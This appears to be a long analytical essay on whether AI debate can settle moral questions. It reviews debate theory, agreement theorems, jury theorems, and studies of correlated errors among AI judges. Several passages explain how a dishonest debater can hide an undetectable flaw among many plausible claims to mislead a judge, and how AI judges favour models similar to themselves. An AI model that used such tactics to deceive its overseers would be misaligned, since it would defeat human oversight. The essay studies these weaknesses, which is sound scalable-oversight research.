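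Their example is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. She must also state how many there are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half in the same way, and so on. After about 20 splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Alice can't win with a false total, and the judge never has to count anything.

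But the judge has to get that last check right. The theorem meets this requirement because the judge can be chosen to fit the problem. For each problem in PSPACE, some program gives the right answer under optimal play when it acts as judge. Nobody knows how to choose a program that can tell whether a duty to rescue someone shrinks when other people could help. A person would have to judge that, and if the person is wrong, optimal play carries the mistake back to the opening answer. Irving and colleagues present the result only as an analogy for debates with human judges.

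The amount of judging is probably not the obstacle. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how many bits of a debate the judge has to read if the debaters have unlimited computing power. One debater writes out every step of the judge's own calculation, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation of a million steps, the judge reads about 20 bits to identify the step and three more to check it. The paper leaves open how these results would change if the judge had to consult people about their values.

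These results weaken the inference from philosophers' disagreement to the failure of AI debate for questions that remain unsettled because the arguments are too long. If an ethical question has a long but checkable argument that nobody has found, as Fermat's last theorem did before it was proved, AI debate has a good chance of doing better than philosophy. The results give no reason to expect this for the Repugnant Conclusion, where philosophers broadly agree on what follows from what and dispute the premises.

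### An argument with no last round

Wei Dai compares philosophy to an endless debate, which makes the last round of a judged debate look more like a handicap. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* describes philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. It is painfully slow, but Dai sees no reason to think there is any kind of problem it can't eventually solve. He likens mathematics to NP, but if philosophy is that general, it must be able to handle extremely complex problems, and any fixed number of rounds may be too few.

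That alone would not be a problem for the PSPACE result, in which debates can get longer as questions do. The comparison with Schmidhuber's machine, which can keep revising its answer, is more worrying because for some questions, no limit set in advance may be long enough.

Suppose someone asks such a machine whether a certain computer program will ever finish running. The machine prints "no", starts the program, and changes its answer to "yes" if the program finishes. The answer changes at most once and is always right in the end. But if the program is still running after a year, nobody can tell from the printed "no" whether that answer is final. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary program can give a definite and correct answer in every case. A debate with a fixed limit can't do so either if the judge follows a program, because an ordinary computer could work out the winner by trying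 every possible exchange.

If moral questions are like this, stopping a debate after eight rounds shows only where the argument stood at that point. The difference between AI debate and philosophy would strengthen the pessimist's case.

Dai doesn't claim to have proved that philosophy works this way. The machine solves a problem only if it settles on the right answer, and the comparison assumes that philosophy will do the same. A process that never settles, or settles on a wrong answer, could look the same for the first two thousand years. Dai explains how philosophers could be approaching moral truth without knowing it, but he gives no evidence that they are.

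Dai also says that philosophers both propose and evaluate arguments, and that the arguments they have encountered gradually change how they do both. Developers might be able to train a system to imitate the evaluation and then search for the arguments it rates most highly. Dai fears that this could end badly, because it leaves out how people come up with arguments and how people themselves change. AI debate may leave out the same things, since a debate judged by a model trained to predict human verdicts comes close to what he describes. A person may return to an argument years later and find that they now accept it, whereas the model would apply the same standards until somebody retrained it.

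### When does the truth have the advantage?

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) uses a simple mathematical model to study how limiting a debate's length affects the verdict. In the model, the world is a long list of features, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. The debaters take turns revealing one feature each. They don't lie, because the judge could catch them. The judge reasons perfectly about what they reveal but allows only a limited number of turns. If each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant features, the judge reaches the right answer, because an honest debater can reveal them all alone. If each has one turn fewer than that, the verdict can be as wrong as possible.

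Some questions put one side of a debate at an unfair disadvantage. Suppose an act is permissible only if it meets ten conditions. It meets them all, but the judge initially thinks each is as likely to fail as to hold. An honest debater with eight turns can establish only eight conditions, while the opponent talks about something else. The judge then sees a one in four chance that the other two both hold, and wrongly concludes that the act is impermissible.

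On other questions, each new fact reverses the answer. For example, a man killed someone, but in self-defence, but in a fight he had started, but after he had tried to walk away. A judge who never expects another reversal will be confident after each statement and change sides after the next. A debater with a weak case can also use up the turns by raising objections that take one turn to make and several to answer. Philosophy lacks this weakness of AI debate because philosophers can take as many turns as they need.

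Kovařík and Carey also derive a warning sign that people can check without knowing the correct answer. If the judge's final opinion depends heavily on who speaks last, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. For example, if the judge would end up 40% confident in a claim with one debater speaking last and 70% confident with the other, at least one of those figures must be off by 15 points or more.

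Debates work much better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, each of which multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed factor, whatever the debaters have already revealed. Each debater's best strategy is then to use their strongest arguments, and the speaking order makes no difference. Even in these conditions, a moral debate can have two opposite outcomes.

### The drowning child before two judges

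To support his argument about famine relief, Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond and seeing a child drowning in it. He ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though his clothes will get muddy.

In a hypothetical case, a charity saves a child's life for every $3,000 it receives. Alice and Bob debate whether a well-paid dentist must keep giving to it until another gift would require her to sacrifice something of comparable moral importance. Alice answers yes and Bob answers no.

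Alice first argues that the dentist would have to save the child in the pond even if it ruined a $3,000 watch, so she should also save a child through the charity at the same price. Bob could object that the charity needs more than $3,000 to save a life, but the judge can check that against trial results and accounts, and Bob will lose if the figure is right. So he objects instead that the child in the pond is in front of the dentist, while the children the charity would save are far away. Alice asks the judge to imagine that the dentist sees on a screen a child drowning in a pond in another country, and can drain the pond by pressing a button, at a cost of $3,000. If she has to press it, distance alone doesn't excuse her from giving to the charity.

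Bob's best reply is that the dentist is alone at the pond, whereas millions of people could give to the charity. Alice answers, as Singer did, that bystanders are not excused just because others are also doing nothing. Bob accepts this when there is one child. But suppose there are fifty children in the water and fifty adults on the bank, and only the dentist goes in. Bob claims that once she has saved one child, she has done her share and may leave the rest to the adults who have done nothing. The philosopher Liam Murphy has defended a principle of this kind. Alice replies that the other children will drown if the dentist stops, and that the children are not to blame for the other adults' inaction.

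The debate has now reached an end claim, which is that people don't have to make up for others who could help and don't. Neither debater has lied or reasoned badly, and there is nothing left to look up. They could invent more pond cases, but the judge would have to make the same judgment in each one.

Two judges, Carla and David, start this debate with no opinion, so their odds are even. Each debater has time to make two arguments. As in Kovařík and Carey's model of independent evidence, each argument multiplies or divides the judge's odds in favour of "yes". The figures are invented and show how strong each argument remains after the best reply to it.

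| Argument | Made by | Carla's odds of "yes" | David's odds of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would have to save the child in the pond | Alice | × 8 | × 8 |
| Distance makes no difference | Alice | × 2 | × 2 |
| Many others could help and don't | Bob | ÷ 3 | ÷ 12 |
| The demands would never end | Bob | ÷ 2 | ÷ 2 |
| Final odds | | 16 to 6 (73%) | 16 to 24 (40%) |

Carla decides for Alice, and David decides for Bob. Both debaters have played optimally, provided that their remaining arguments are weaker. If each has one argument left that would change the odds by a factor of 1.5, neither could have done better by using it in place of one they chose, and an extra round in which both used it would leave the odds unchanged. So further rounds and better debaters wouldn't change either verdict, but a different judge could. A judge will side with Bob if they divide the odds by more than 8 because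 others could help, and with Alice if they divide by less.

In Kovařík and Carey's model, unbiased judges start from the true probabilities, so at least one of Carla and David would have to be biased for them to differ like this. If the question were about handwritten digits, experimenters could find out who was biased by counting how often a dark pixel in a certain place goes with a seven. But nobody can find out how often the presence of other helpers limits a duty by counting cases. And if the moral question has no single answer, there may be no true probabilities for either judge to get wrong.

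The debate therefore stops roughly where philosophers' arguments about Singer do. It gets there faster and identifies the premise on which the verdict depends, which would help anyone trying to decide what to think. But if most questions people would ask a moral oracle depend on claims like this one, the inference from philosophers' disagreement still holds.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

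Alice and Bob know where they disagree, but debaters in a longer argument may not. Barnes and Christiano tested debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges, and found that a debater with the wrong answer could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find.

They illustrate this with a huge number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that no prime factor lies below X and none lies above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which without factoring the number, and dividing the ranges further doesn't help.

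Barnes and Christiano also describe a method that a dishonest debater could use in other subjects. The debater picks many supporting claims, each of which is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten such claims are all true is only about one in a thousand, but neither debater knows which ones are false.

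The judge can't distrust arguments for being long, because honest ones may be long too. If an argument has a thousand steps and one mistake, an honest debater who checks a hundred steps at random has a one in ten chance of finding the mistake. Otherwise, the judge sees a hundred sound steps, just as they would if the argument were honest.

This removes much of what the PSPACE result seemed to offer, since that result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters have only polynomial time, judges can trust only conclusions in MA, a class much like NP except that the checker may use randomness.

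Philosophers who reject the Repugnant Conclusion are also sure that some step in the argument for it is wrong, and they disagree about which one. But that argument is short enough for anyone to examine every step, so a method for handling long arguments might not help them.

### Arguments that survive small doubts

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) sets out rules that let an honest debater win with a feasible amount of computing. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. To avoid this, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the debaters different jobs. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator states how probable each one is. The prover then picks one, states whether the estimate is too high or too low,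 and breaks that claim down in turn. In the last round, human judgment decides the remaining claim. To score well, the prover has to find estimates that are badly wrong and identify the direction of the error.

Suppose the prover has hidden one false claim among a hundred and doesn't know which it is. The estimator can win without finding the flaw by giving every claim a 99% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is almost certainly true, so the estimate is off by only one percentage point and the prover gains almost nothing.

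But an estimator could also cast a little doubt on each of a hundred true claims. The protocol therefore works for an honest prover only if the prover can find a stable argument, meaning one where small changes in the probabilities of the parts have little effect on the conclusion. For example, if 20 of 30 studies support a drug, the claim that most studies support it remains true even if four of the 20 turn out to be wrong. The honest prover must also be able to answer every smaller claim correctly. If the prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects even a true answer, because false answers could otherwise get through in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected an error in their original definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

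Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but doubted that it should much change anyone's view of whether hidden flaws are a problem. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples she and Christiano had found.

Moral arguments can easily fail the stability test. Singer's argument about the dentist depends on at least five claims: that she must save the child in the pond, that distance makes no difference, that other people who could help make no difference, that the money saves lives, and that she gives up nothing comparably important. If each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that the argument fails could be as high as 25%, the most that five such doubts can produce.

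A debater might make a moral argument more stable by collecting many separate considerations in its favour, as with the drug studies. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, report a proof that stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence. They leave open how often debaters can find such evidence, and whether a judge could tell that it was independent. This gap is serious for debates about ethics. If David's reactions to ten cases about ponds and bystanders all come from one belief about fair shares, the cases are worth little more than one piece of evidence, even though they look like ten.

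Stability also can't determine what the judge should think of the end claim. In the last round, the protocol scores the estimator's probability against human judgment, which the proofs assume is correct. The estimator would learn to give Bob's claim about fair shares a low probability if Carla were the judge and a high one if David were. The protocol would therefore produce opposite answers with the two judges while working as designed.

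Charlie Steiner raised a related problem in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. He asked what would happen if people had a systematic bias, such as always rating claims with negative sentiment as improbable. Irving replied that this could lead to bad results even if people evaluated the whole argument instead of using debate to shorten it. He thought some protocols might withstand certain kinds of systematic error, but called the problem "a big issue".

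Prover-estimator debate could be more useful for the factual parts of moral questions. The evidence on whether $3,000 saves a child's life comes from many studies and estimates, some of them independent of one another. Carla and David have no moral reason to disagree about what that evidence shows.

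## When should debaters agree, and when is their agreement evidence?

Mathematicians have proved theorems about when rational people must come to agree, and others about when agreement makes people likely to be right. Moral debate doesn't meet most of the conditions that would force agreement. It is harder to tell whether it meets the conditions under which agreement is evidence, and those matter more to anyone who wants moral answers from AI debate.

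### What Aumann's theorem requires

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people cannot knowingly disagree about a probability if they meet three conditions. They update their opinions by Bayes's theorem. They have a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Their current estimates are common knowledge, so each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Their estimates must then be equal, even if they have seen different evidence and never describe it to each other.

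Suppose Alice and Bob both start out 50% confident that a malaria programme saves lives, and each privately reads one of two independent trials. Alice's result is four times as likely if the programme works as if it doesn't, so she moves to 80%. Bob's is half as likely if it works, so he moves to 33%. When Alice announces her 80%, Bob can infer that her evidence multiplied her odds by four. He multiplies his own odds of 1 to 2 by four and gets 2 to 1, or 67%. Alice makes the same calculation from his 33% and also arrives at 67%, so they agree without either having mentioned a trial.

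People rarely talk the way Aumann's assumptions imply they should. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines Bob putting the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and Alice replying that it is 90%. Most people in Alice's place would hope to move Bob up to 10% or 15%. Under Aumann's assumptions, she should expect him to move to 90% on average, because he should treat her number as a summary of evidence he hasn't seen.

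In 2005 Aaronson proved that two people can reach approximate agreement without an absurdly long conversation, though he had suspected that the length required was why people fail to agree. To get within ε of each other, with a probability of at most δ that they fail, they need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. Getting within ten percentage points with 90% probability therefore takes on the order of 1,000 messages, each of which can be as short as two bits. The number does not depend on how much the two people know. The thinking between messages can require far more work, since his procedure for people with limited computing power can take more than 2 to the power of 36,864 steps even for very rough agreement, though he expects that others could improve on it.

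If the length of the conversation isn't what prevents agreement, a more likely explanation is that people lack a common prior. A common prior already assigns a probability to every reading of a sentence and every way of weighing evidence, so people who share one can't disagree for the reasons they give, such as reading a sentence differently or weighing the same evidence by different criteria. Aaronson also asks what entitles anyone to favour their own prior, when for all they know it was "switched by accident" with someone else's at birth. That is a good reason to be less confident in one's moral starting points, but it doesn't show which ones to adopt instead.

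Agreement of this kind also need not be accurate. Aaronson points out that two people who ignored all their evidence and answered 50% would agree at once. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) states the theorem for a prior that is "common and correct", but Aumann's proof needs only a common one. A correct prior would connect the agreement to the truth, but nobody knows how to check whether a moral prior is correct. The question of when an agreed estimate is approximately right is open even outside ethics, according to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024).

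AI debaters don't meet Aumann's conditions because they are trying to win, so the opinions they announce are not honest estimates. Two copies of one model have something close to a common prior and might agree quickly if developers rewarded them for honesty, but the judge would then learn little beyond what that model already believed.

### When shared evidence is enough

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that people can come to agree without a common prior. Their priors need only agree about what is possible, meaning that neither person gives zero probability to any course of events the other considers possible. This condition is stricter than it sounds because it covers infinitely long courses of events. If they observe the same stream of evidence and update by Bayes's theorem, their predictions about everything still to come will almost certainly become as close as anyone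 likes.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time. Alice is 99% sure that it favours heads, and Bob is 99% sure that it favours tails. Each head multiplies the odds that it favours heads by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. If the coin does favour heads, it takes about 25 tosses on average to get ten more heads than tails. At that point Bob is 98% sure that it favours heads, and his original opinion hardly matters.

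Moral debate has no such stream of tosses to settle the end claim that Carla and David disagree about. The theorem is also about predictions. Two people could learn to predict exactly how anyone will answer any version of the footbridge case, and so agree about all future observations, but still disagree about whether it is wrong to push the man, because no future observation will show whether it is.

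### One argument that moves people apart

More evidence can even move rational people's views further apart if they disagree about what an intuition is evidence for. Suppose Erin and Frank are each 50% confident that people have stronger duties to members of their own community than to strangers. Both find the idea intuitive. They then hear an argument about a psychological finding (invented, like the figures) that people feel this duty most strongly toward those who can return a favour.

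Erin thinks that moral intuitions usually respond to real moral reasons. If there are special duties to one's community, she thinks they come from a history of mutual help, so an accurate intuition would be strongest toward people who take part in it. If there are no such duties, she thinks the feeling is probably just familiarity, which wouldn't depend on favours. She gives the finding a probability of 0.6 if the duties exist and 0.3 if they don't, so it doubles her odds that they exist, raising her probability from 50% to 67%.

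Frank thinks that moral intuitions are often self-interest in disguise. If people have special duties to their community, he would expect an accurate intuition to be just as strong toward a neighbour too ill to repay anyone. If they don't, he would expect the feeling to benefit whoever has it. So he gives the finding a probability of 0.3 if the duties exist and 0.6 if they don't, and lowers his probability that they exist to 33%.

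Neither has made a mistake in updating. They started with the same confidence in the conclusion, but they didn't have a common prior, because they disagreed about what the intuition shows. More evidence of this kind would move them further apart. After five such independent findings, Erin would be at 97% and Frank at 3%.

Philosophers do disagree in this way. Julia Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, describes intense disputes over whether intuitions count as evidence in philosophy. Michael Smith and Parfit, who expected people to converge under ideal conditions, would have to show that these disputes would also end under those conditions. Erin and Frank could debate which intuitions to trust, but they would probably have to rely on other intuitions to decide who had won.

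### Betz's simulated debates

The philosopher Gregor Betz used computer simulations to study whether argument brings people to agree and whether it brings them closer to the truth. In *Debate Dynamics* (2013), each simulated debater accepts or rejects every claim on a list. Valid arguments then enter the debate one by one, each linking some of the claims. If an argument shows that a debater's position is inconsistent, the debater changes as few answers as possible to make it consistent.

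Singer's argument about famine relief, for example, has two premises and a conclusion in simplified form. There are eight ways to accept or reject these three claims, and the argument rules out only one, accepting both premises but rejecting the conclusion. A debater who holds that position can give up either premise or accept the conclusion. Two debaters may therefore revise the same position differently, as Anna and Ben did.

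Betz's debaters generally moved closer to one another, and closer to the truth, as arguments accumulated and left fewer consistent positions. A rough calculation suggests how many arguments this could take. With 20 claims, there are 1,048,576 possible positions. If each argument ruled out an eighth of the remaining positions, about 276,000 would be left after ten arguments and about 1,300 after fifty. It would take about 104 arguments to leave only one.

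In the simulations, one position is true by stipulation, and no valid argument can rule it out. If only one consistent position is left, all the debaters must hold it and it must be true. Before that, they can agree on a false position that hasn't yet been ruled out. Agreement in the model is therefore good evidence of truth late in a debate, when the arguments have eliminated most of the alternatives, and much weaker evidence early on.

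This gives optimists a clear account of how argument could eventually succeed, but it works only if there are enough valid arguments to eliminate every false position. There may not be enough in ethics, as the Repugnant Conclusion suggests. If utilitarianism and some form of deontology are both fully consistent, no number of valid arguments will eliminate either.

Felix Kopecky used a model of the same kind in *Argumentation-Induced Rational Issue Polarisation* (2022) and found that simulated debaters could divide into opposing camps even though none of them was biased or forgetful. The division was worse when debaters argued in ways that strengthened their own positions and milder when they argued from premises their opponents accepted, a practice Moulton disliked. AI debaters have a reason to argue from the judge's premises, which should help to persuade that judge of one side but wouldn't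 make two judges with different premises agree.

### When is a majority likely to be right?

Even when people agree, their agreement may not be a sign of truth. The standard result on this question is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If the members of a group vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has a better than even chance of being right, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

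For example, if each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three judges, 75% with 11, and about 98% with 101. If each judge is right only 51% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 58% of the time. Below 50%, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right. If each judge is right 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time, so asking one judge would be much better than asking all of them.

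Condorcet's result assumes that the judges vote independently, and real judges often share sources of error. Statisticians measure the loss with a formula for the variance of an average. If n verdicts each have variance v, and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Independent verdicts would have an average with variance v/n. The n verdicts are therefore only as precise as this number of independent ones:

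n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If 100 verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent verdicts is 100/50.5, or about two. Adding more judges barely helps, because this number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which here is two.

The effect on the majority can be even worse than the formula suggests. Suppose that 101 judges attended the same school. Each judge repeats the school's view with probability 0.71 and otherwise decides independently. The school is right 60% of the time, and so are judges who decide for themselves. The correlation between any two judges' verdicts is about 0.5. When the school is right, about 89 judges vote correctly, and when it is wrong, only about 18 do. So the majority sides with the school on almost every question and is right 60% of the time, the same as a single judge. If the probability of repeating the school's view is only 0.3, the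 correlation falls to 0.09, but the majority is still right only about 62% of the time.

### Would agreement among philosophers be evidence?

In the 2020 survey, moral realists outnumbered anti-realists by about 600 people. Suppose the respondents were independent and each had just a 51% chance of being right. Someone who began with even odds would then have to conclude from the survey alone that the odds in favour of moral realism were more than ten billion to one. Nobody draws this conclusion, so philosophers must share errors, have less than a 51% chance of being right, or both.

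Julia Smith thinks the problem is philosophers' reliability. She thinks they are probably independent enough, because Condorcet's theorem can still hold when voters influence each other somewhat. Voting a certain way just because someone else did is a problem, but philosophers seldom follow a leader like that. People can listen to each other's arguments and still make up their own minds.

Her doubts come from research on myside bias, the tendency to look for, produce and evaluate evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. In an experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979), supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each group found the study that supported its own view more convincing. Later research found little or no connection between intelligence and this bias,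 so philosophers' ability gives them little or no protection against it.

If philosophers are biased in this way, they will probably keep the answer they started with, whether it is right or wrong. So the group's reliability depends mostly on what its members thought before they studied the question. Julia Smith allows that on some questions most of them may have started with the truth. For example, most people believe in a world outside their minds before they take up philosophy, and they are presumably right. But to identify these questions, we would need to know the answers already. She concludes that agreement among philosophers is "epistemically uninformative" for many questions, meaning it gives no reason to believe what they agree on.

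One objection is that scientists have the same bias, yet their agreement is surely good evidence. She replies with Chalmers's point that scientists, unlike philosophers, have evidence that few people can deny, and adds that they can often settle a dispute by collecting more of it. For example, many eighteenth-century chemists believed that things release a substance called phlogiston when they burn. They repeatedly revised the theory to fit new experiments, but by the early 1800s they had given it up because it had become too hard to reconcile with the results.

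Julia Smith's argument is strong for questions on which people have firm opinions before they study them, including most practical questions in ethics. She expects less bias on narrow technical questions, though even there philosophers may become attached to a view as students. G. A. Cohen observed that most of his Oxford contemporaries accepted the distinction between truths that depend only on meaning and truths that also depend on facts, while most of those who studied at Harvard did not. Smith uses his observation to show that philosophers form convictions early. It also casts doubt on their independence, because graduates of one department resemble the judges who went to the same school.

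However, her conclusion seems too sweeping for people who have changed their minds. She accepts that some philosophers do, even on questions they feel strongly about, and says that bias makes such conversions rare. Their rarity is a reason to pay attention to them. Suppose that people who already believe a conclusion will endorse a sound argument for it 95% of the time and an unsound one 90% of the time. The endorsement of one such person multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by only 1.06. If people who reject the conclusion endorse a sound argument 20% of the time and an unsound one 5% of the time, the endorsement of one of them multiplies the odds by four. (These figures are also invented.)

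So people's starting views may matter more than how many of them agree. The PhilPapers surveys provide little evidence about this, since most respondents had taken sides long before they answered. An AI debate could provide more if experimenters recorded each judge's opinion before and after it, as Irving and colleagues suggest doing at several points. They could then count the verdicts of judges who began on the losing side separately from those of judges who began on the winning side.

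### AI models make the same mistakes

If developers asked dozens of models to judge the same AI debate, they might not get many independent opinions. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so the models may share many errors. Researchers have measured this in several ways.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that corrects for the agreement we would expect by chance. The correction is important because accurate models agree a lot simply by being right. If two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly and their errors are independent, they will choose the same answer about 81% of the time. The measure is

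(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so two such models that agree 90% of the time score about 0.46. A score of 0 means that they agree no more than independent models would. (The full version also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.) Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers.

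They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge marked a small model from its own family as correct 71% of the time and a large model from another family as correct 67% of the time, although their accuracy on multiple-choice tests was 41% and 51%. This bias remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The evidence is correlational and covers questions with definite answers, so it does not show how similarity affects the judging of debates.

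Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of four-option questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, mostly with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did pairs of accurate models, even when different companies made them. Two models from different companies with no known connection gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

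A more recent test used legal questions, which are closer to the disputes a moral judge would face. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote failed to select an available right answer on about 14% of them.

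Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the variance formula to nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. A majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had been independent, but it was right only 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges.

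Several plausible remedies failed. When Kohli asked the judges to reason step by step, the correlation rose to 0.46. Choosing one judge from each family did not help, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators provided about twice as many independent votes as the AI panel, but this estimate rests on sampling from pooled human answers, so it may miss errors that particular groups of people share. The answer key also records only what most people thought, so an "error" on a sentence that divided people might be a reasonable minority opinion.

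The models vary somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the writing of 38 models by compressing pairs of models' answers together. The more patterns two texts share, the smaller the combined file. After a correction for which characters the models used, the pairs with the fewest shared patterns had about half as much overlap in their mistakes beyond chance as the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167, where 0 is chance). Differences in the meaning of their answers did not predict shared mistakes. Developers might therefore be able to select less similar judges, or train deliberately different ones, but even the least similar pairs shared more mistakes than expected by chance.

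Shared errors are a problem for the debaters as well as the judges. If Bob's argument has a flaw that neither he nor Alice can see, she won't point it out. The 2018 claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie doesn't help when the opponent can't see the flaw. The judge may take Alice's silence as a sign that there was nothing to object to.

### Do AI models share moral and philosophical opinions?

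None of those tests was about morality, but there is some evidence that AI models also resemble one another in their moral judgments. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' ratings of short descriptions of wrongdoing with people's ratings. The models ranked the kinds of wrong in roughly the same order as people did, but on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. A panel of such models could unanimously favor fairness over loyalty just because all its members share this leaning.

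Models can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) asked people and models to select the moral principles behind their judgments. The most advanced models agreed with one another more closely than the people did, particularly on principles of common-sense morality, but they agreed much less with the people. The overlap was smallest for principles about duties, where on average only 23.5% of the principles selected by either people or models were selected by both. This matters for debate because two judges who approve of a verdict for different reasons may disagree as soon as the case changes slightly.

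Pizzochero and Dellaferrera's *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) is the most direct comparison of people's and machines' philosophical views, though it covers the philosophy of science, not ethics. It used a survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science had rated 30 statements about whether science describes reality, such as "Electrons exist." GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, then rated the same statements from 0 to 100 while impersonating each of the 535 people, based on a physicist's field and experience or a philosopher's declared position.

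On average, the machines' mean ratings differed from the humans' by 8.4 points for the physicists and 8.9 for the philosophers. The machines' ratings were much less spread out, with standard deviations smaller by 14.7 points for the physicists and 12.2 for the philosophers. They clustered around the middle of their range, while human opinions were often scattered across the whole scale or concentrated at one end. The machines' answers were also more consistent with one another than a typical person's were.

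One model produced all 535 machine responses, and it had learned from what people had written about science, so the similarity between its average answers and those of the 535 people doesn't independently confirm what the people thought. The narrower spread of the machine answers also doesn't mean that any disagreement had been resolved. The model could have settled near the average opinion without considering any arguments, and opinions can be consistent but wrong. A newer model, or one that argued before it answered, might behave differently.

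One way to test whether a verdict is stable is to change the judge, but these results weaken that test. If both judges are AI models, they may agree only because they share a leaning. The test is more demanding if the new judge is a person with a different moral outlook, or at least a model that usually disagrees with the first on similar questions.

Kohli needed an answer key to measure how often unanimous judges were wrong, and moral questions don't have one. If nine AI judges all sided with Alice, they might have recognised a moral truth or learned the same opinion from the same books, and their votes would be the same either way. Researchers could use related factual questions, such as what the charity's trials show, to estimate how correlated the judges' errors are. But judges who make different mistakes about trial results may still all make the same mistake about duties.

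## What have AI debates on moral questions shown?

Experiments on moral debates can measure how often AI models change their verdicts and what makes them change, but not how often the verdicts are right, because there is no answer key. As a baseline, experiments on questions with known answers show how much debate helps when someone can check the answer.

### When somebody knows the answer

The newest results for human judges are fairly encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports tests in which 507 people judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended a true statement and another defended a false one, each in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose the true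 statement 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards. In a control condition called consultancy, a single model defended one of the statements and answered the judge's questions. Accuracy did not really change in that condition, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debates corrected many false beliefs, but the judges still weren't very accurate afterwards. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. If all 92 had guessed, there would have been about a 9% chance of 53 or more being right. Small groups did somewhat better when the researchers took a majority vote of their members' verdicts, with 43.1% right before the debate and 62.5% after it. Discussing the debate with other judges brought no further improvement.

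Debates had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. One small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% accuracy after reading them. In other tests, the researchers instructed three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false belief about the subject. Reading the debate raised accuracy from 91.2% to 97.1% among copies with the true belief and lowered it from 10.9% to 3.9% among those with the false one, so the debate reinforced both beliefs. When the copies then discussed the case, those in the minority changed their answers about three times as often as those in the majority (25.1% against 8.2%), and they were at least as likely to give up right answers as wrong ones.

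In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal offer an explanation of why debate helps only some AI judges. In their experiment, one model solved a programming or logic problem, a second model agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the first model defended its solution without a critic. In three of the five sets of models, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two sets.

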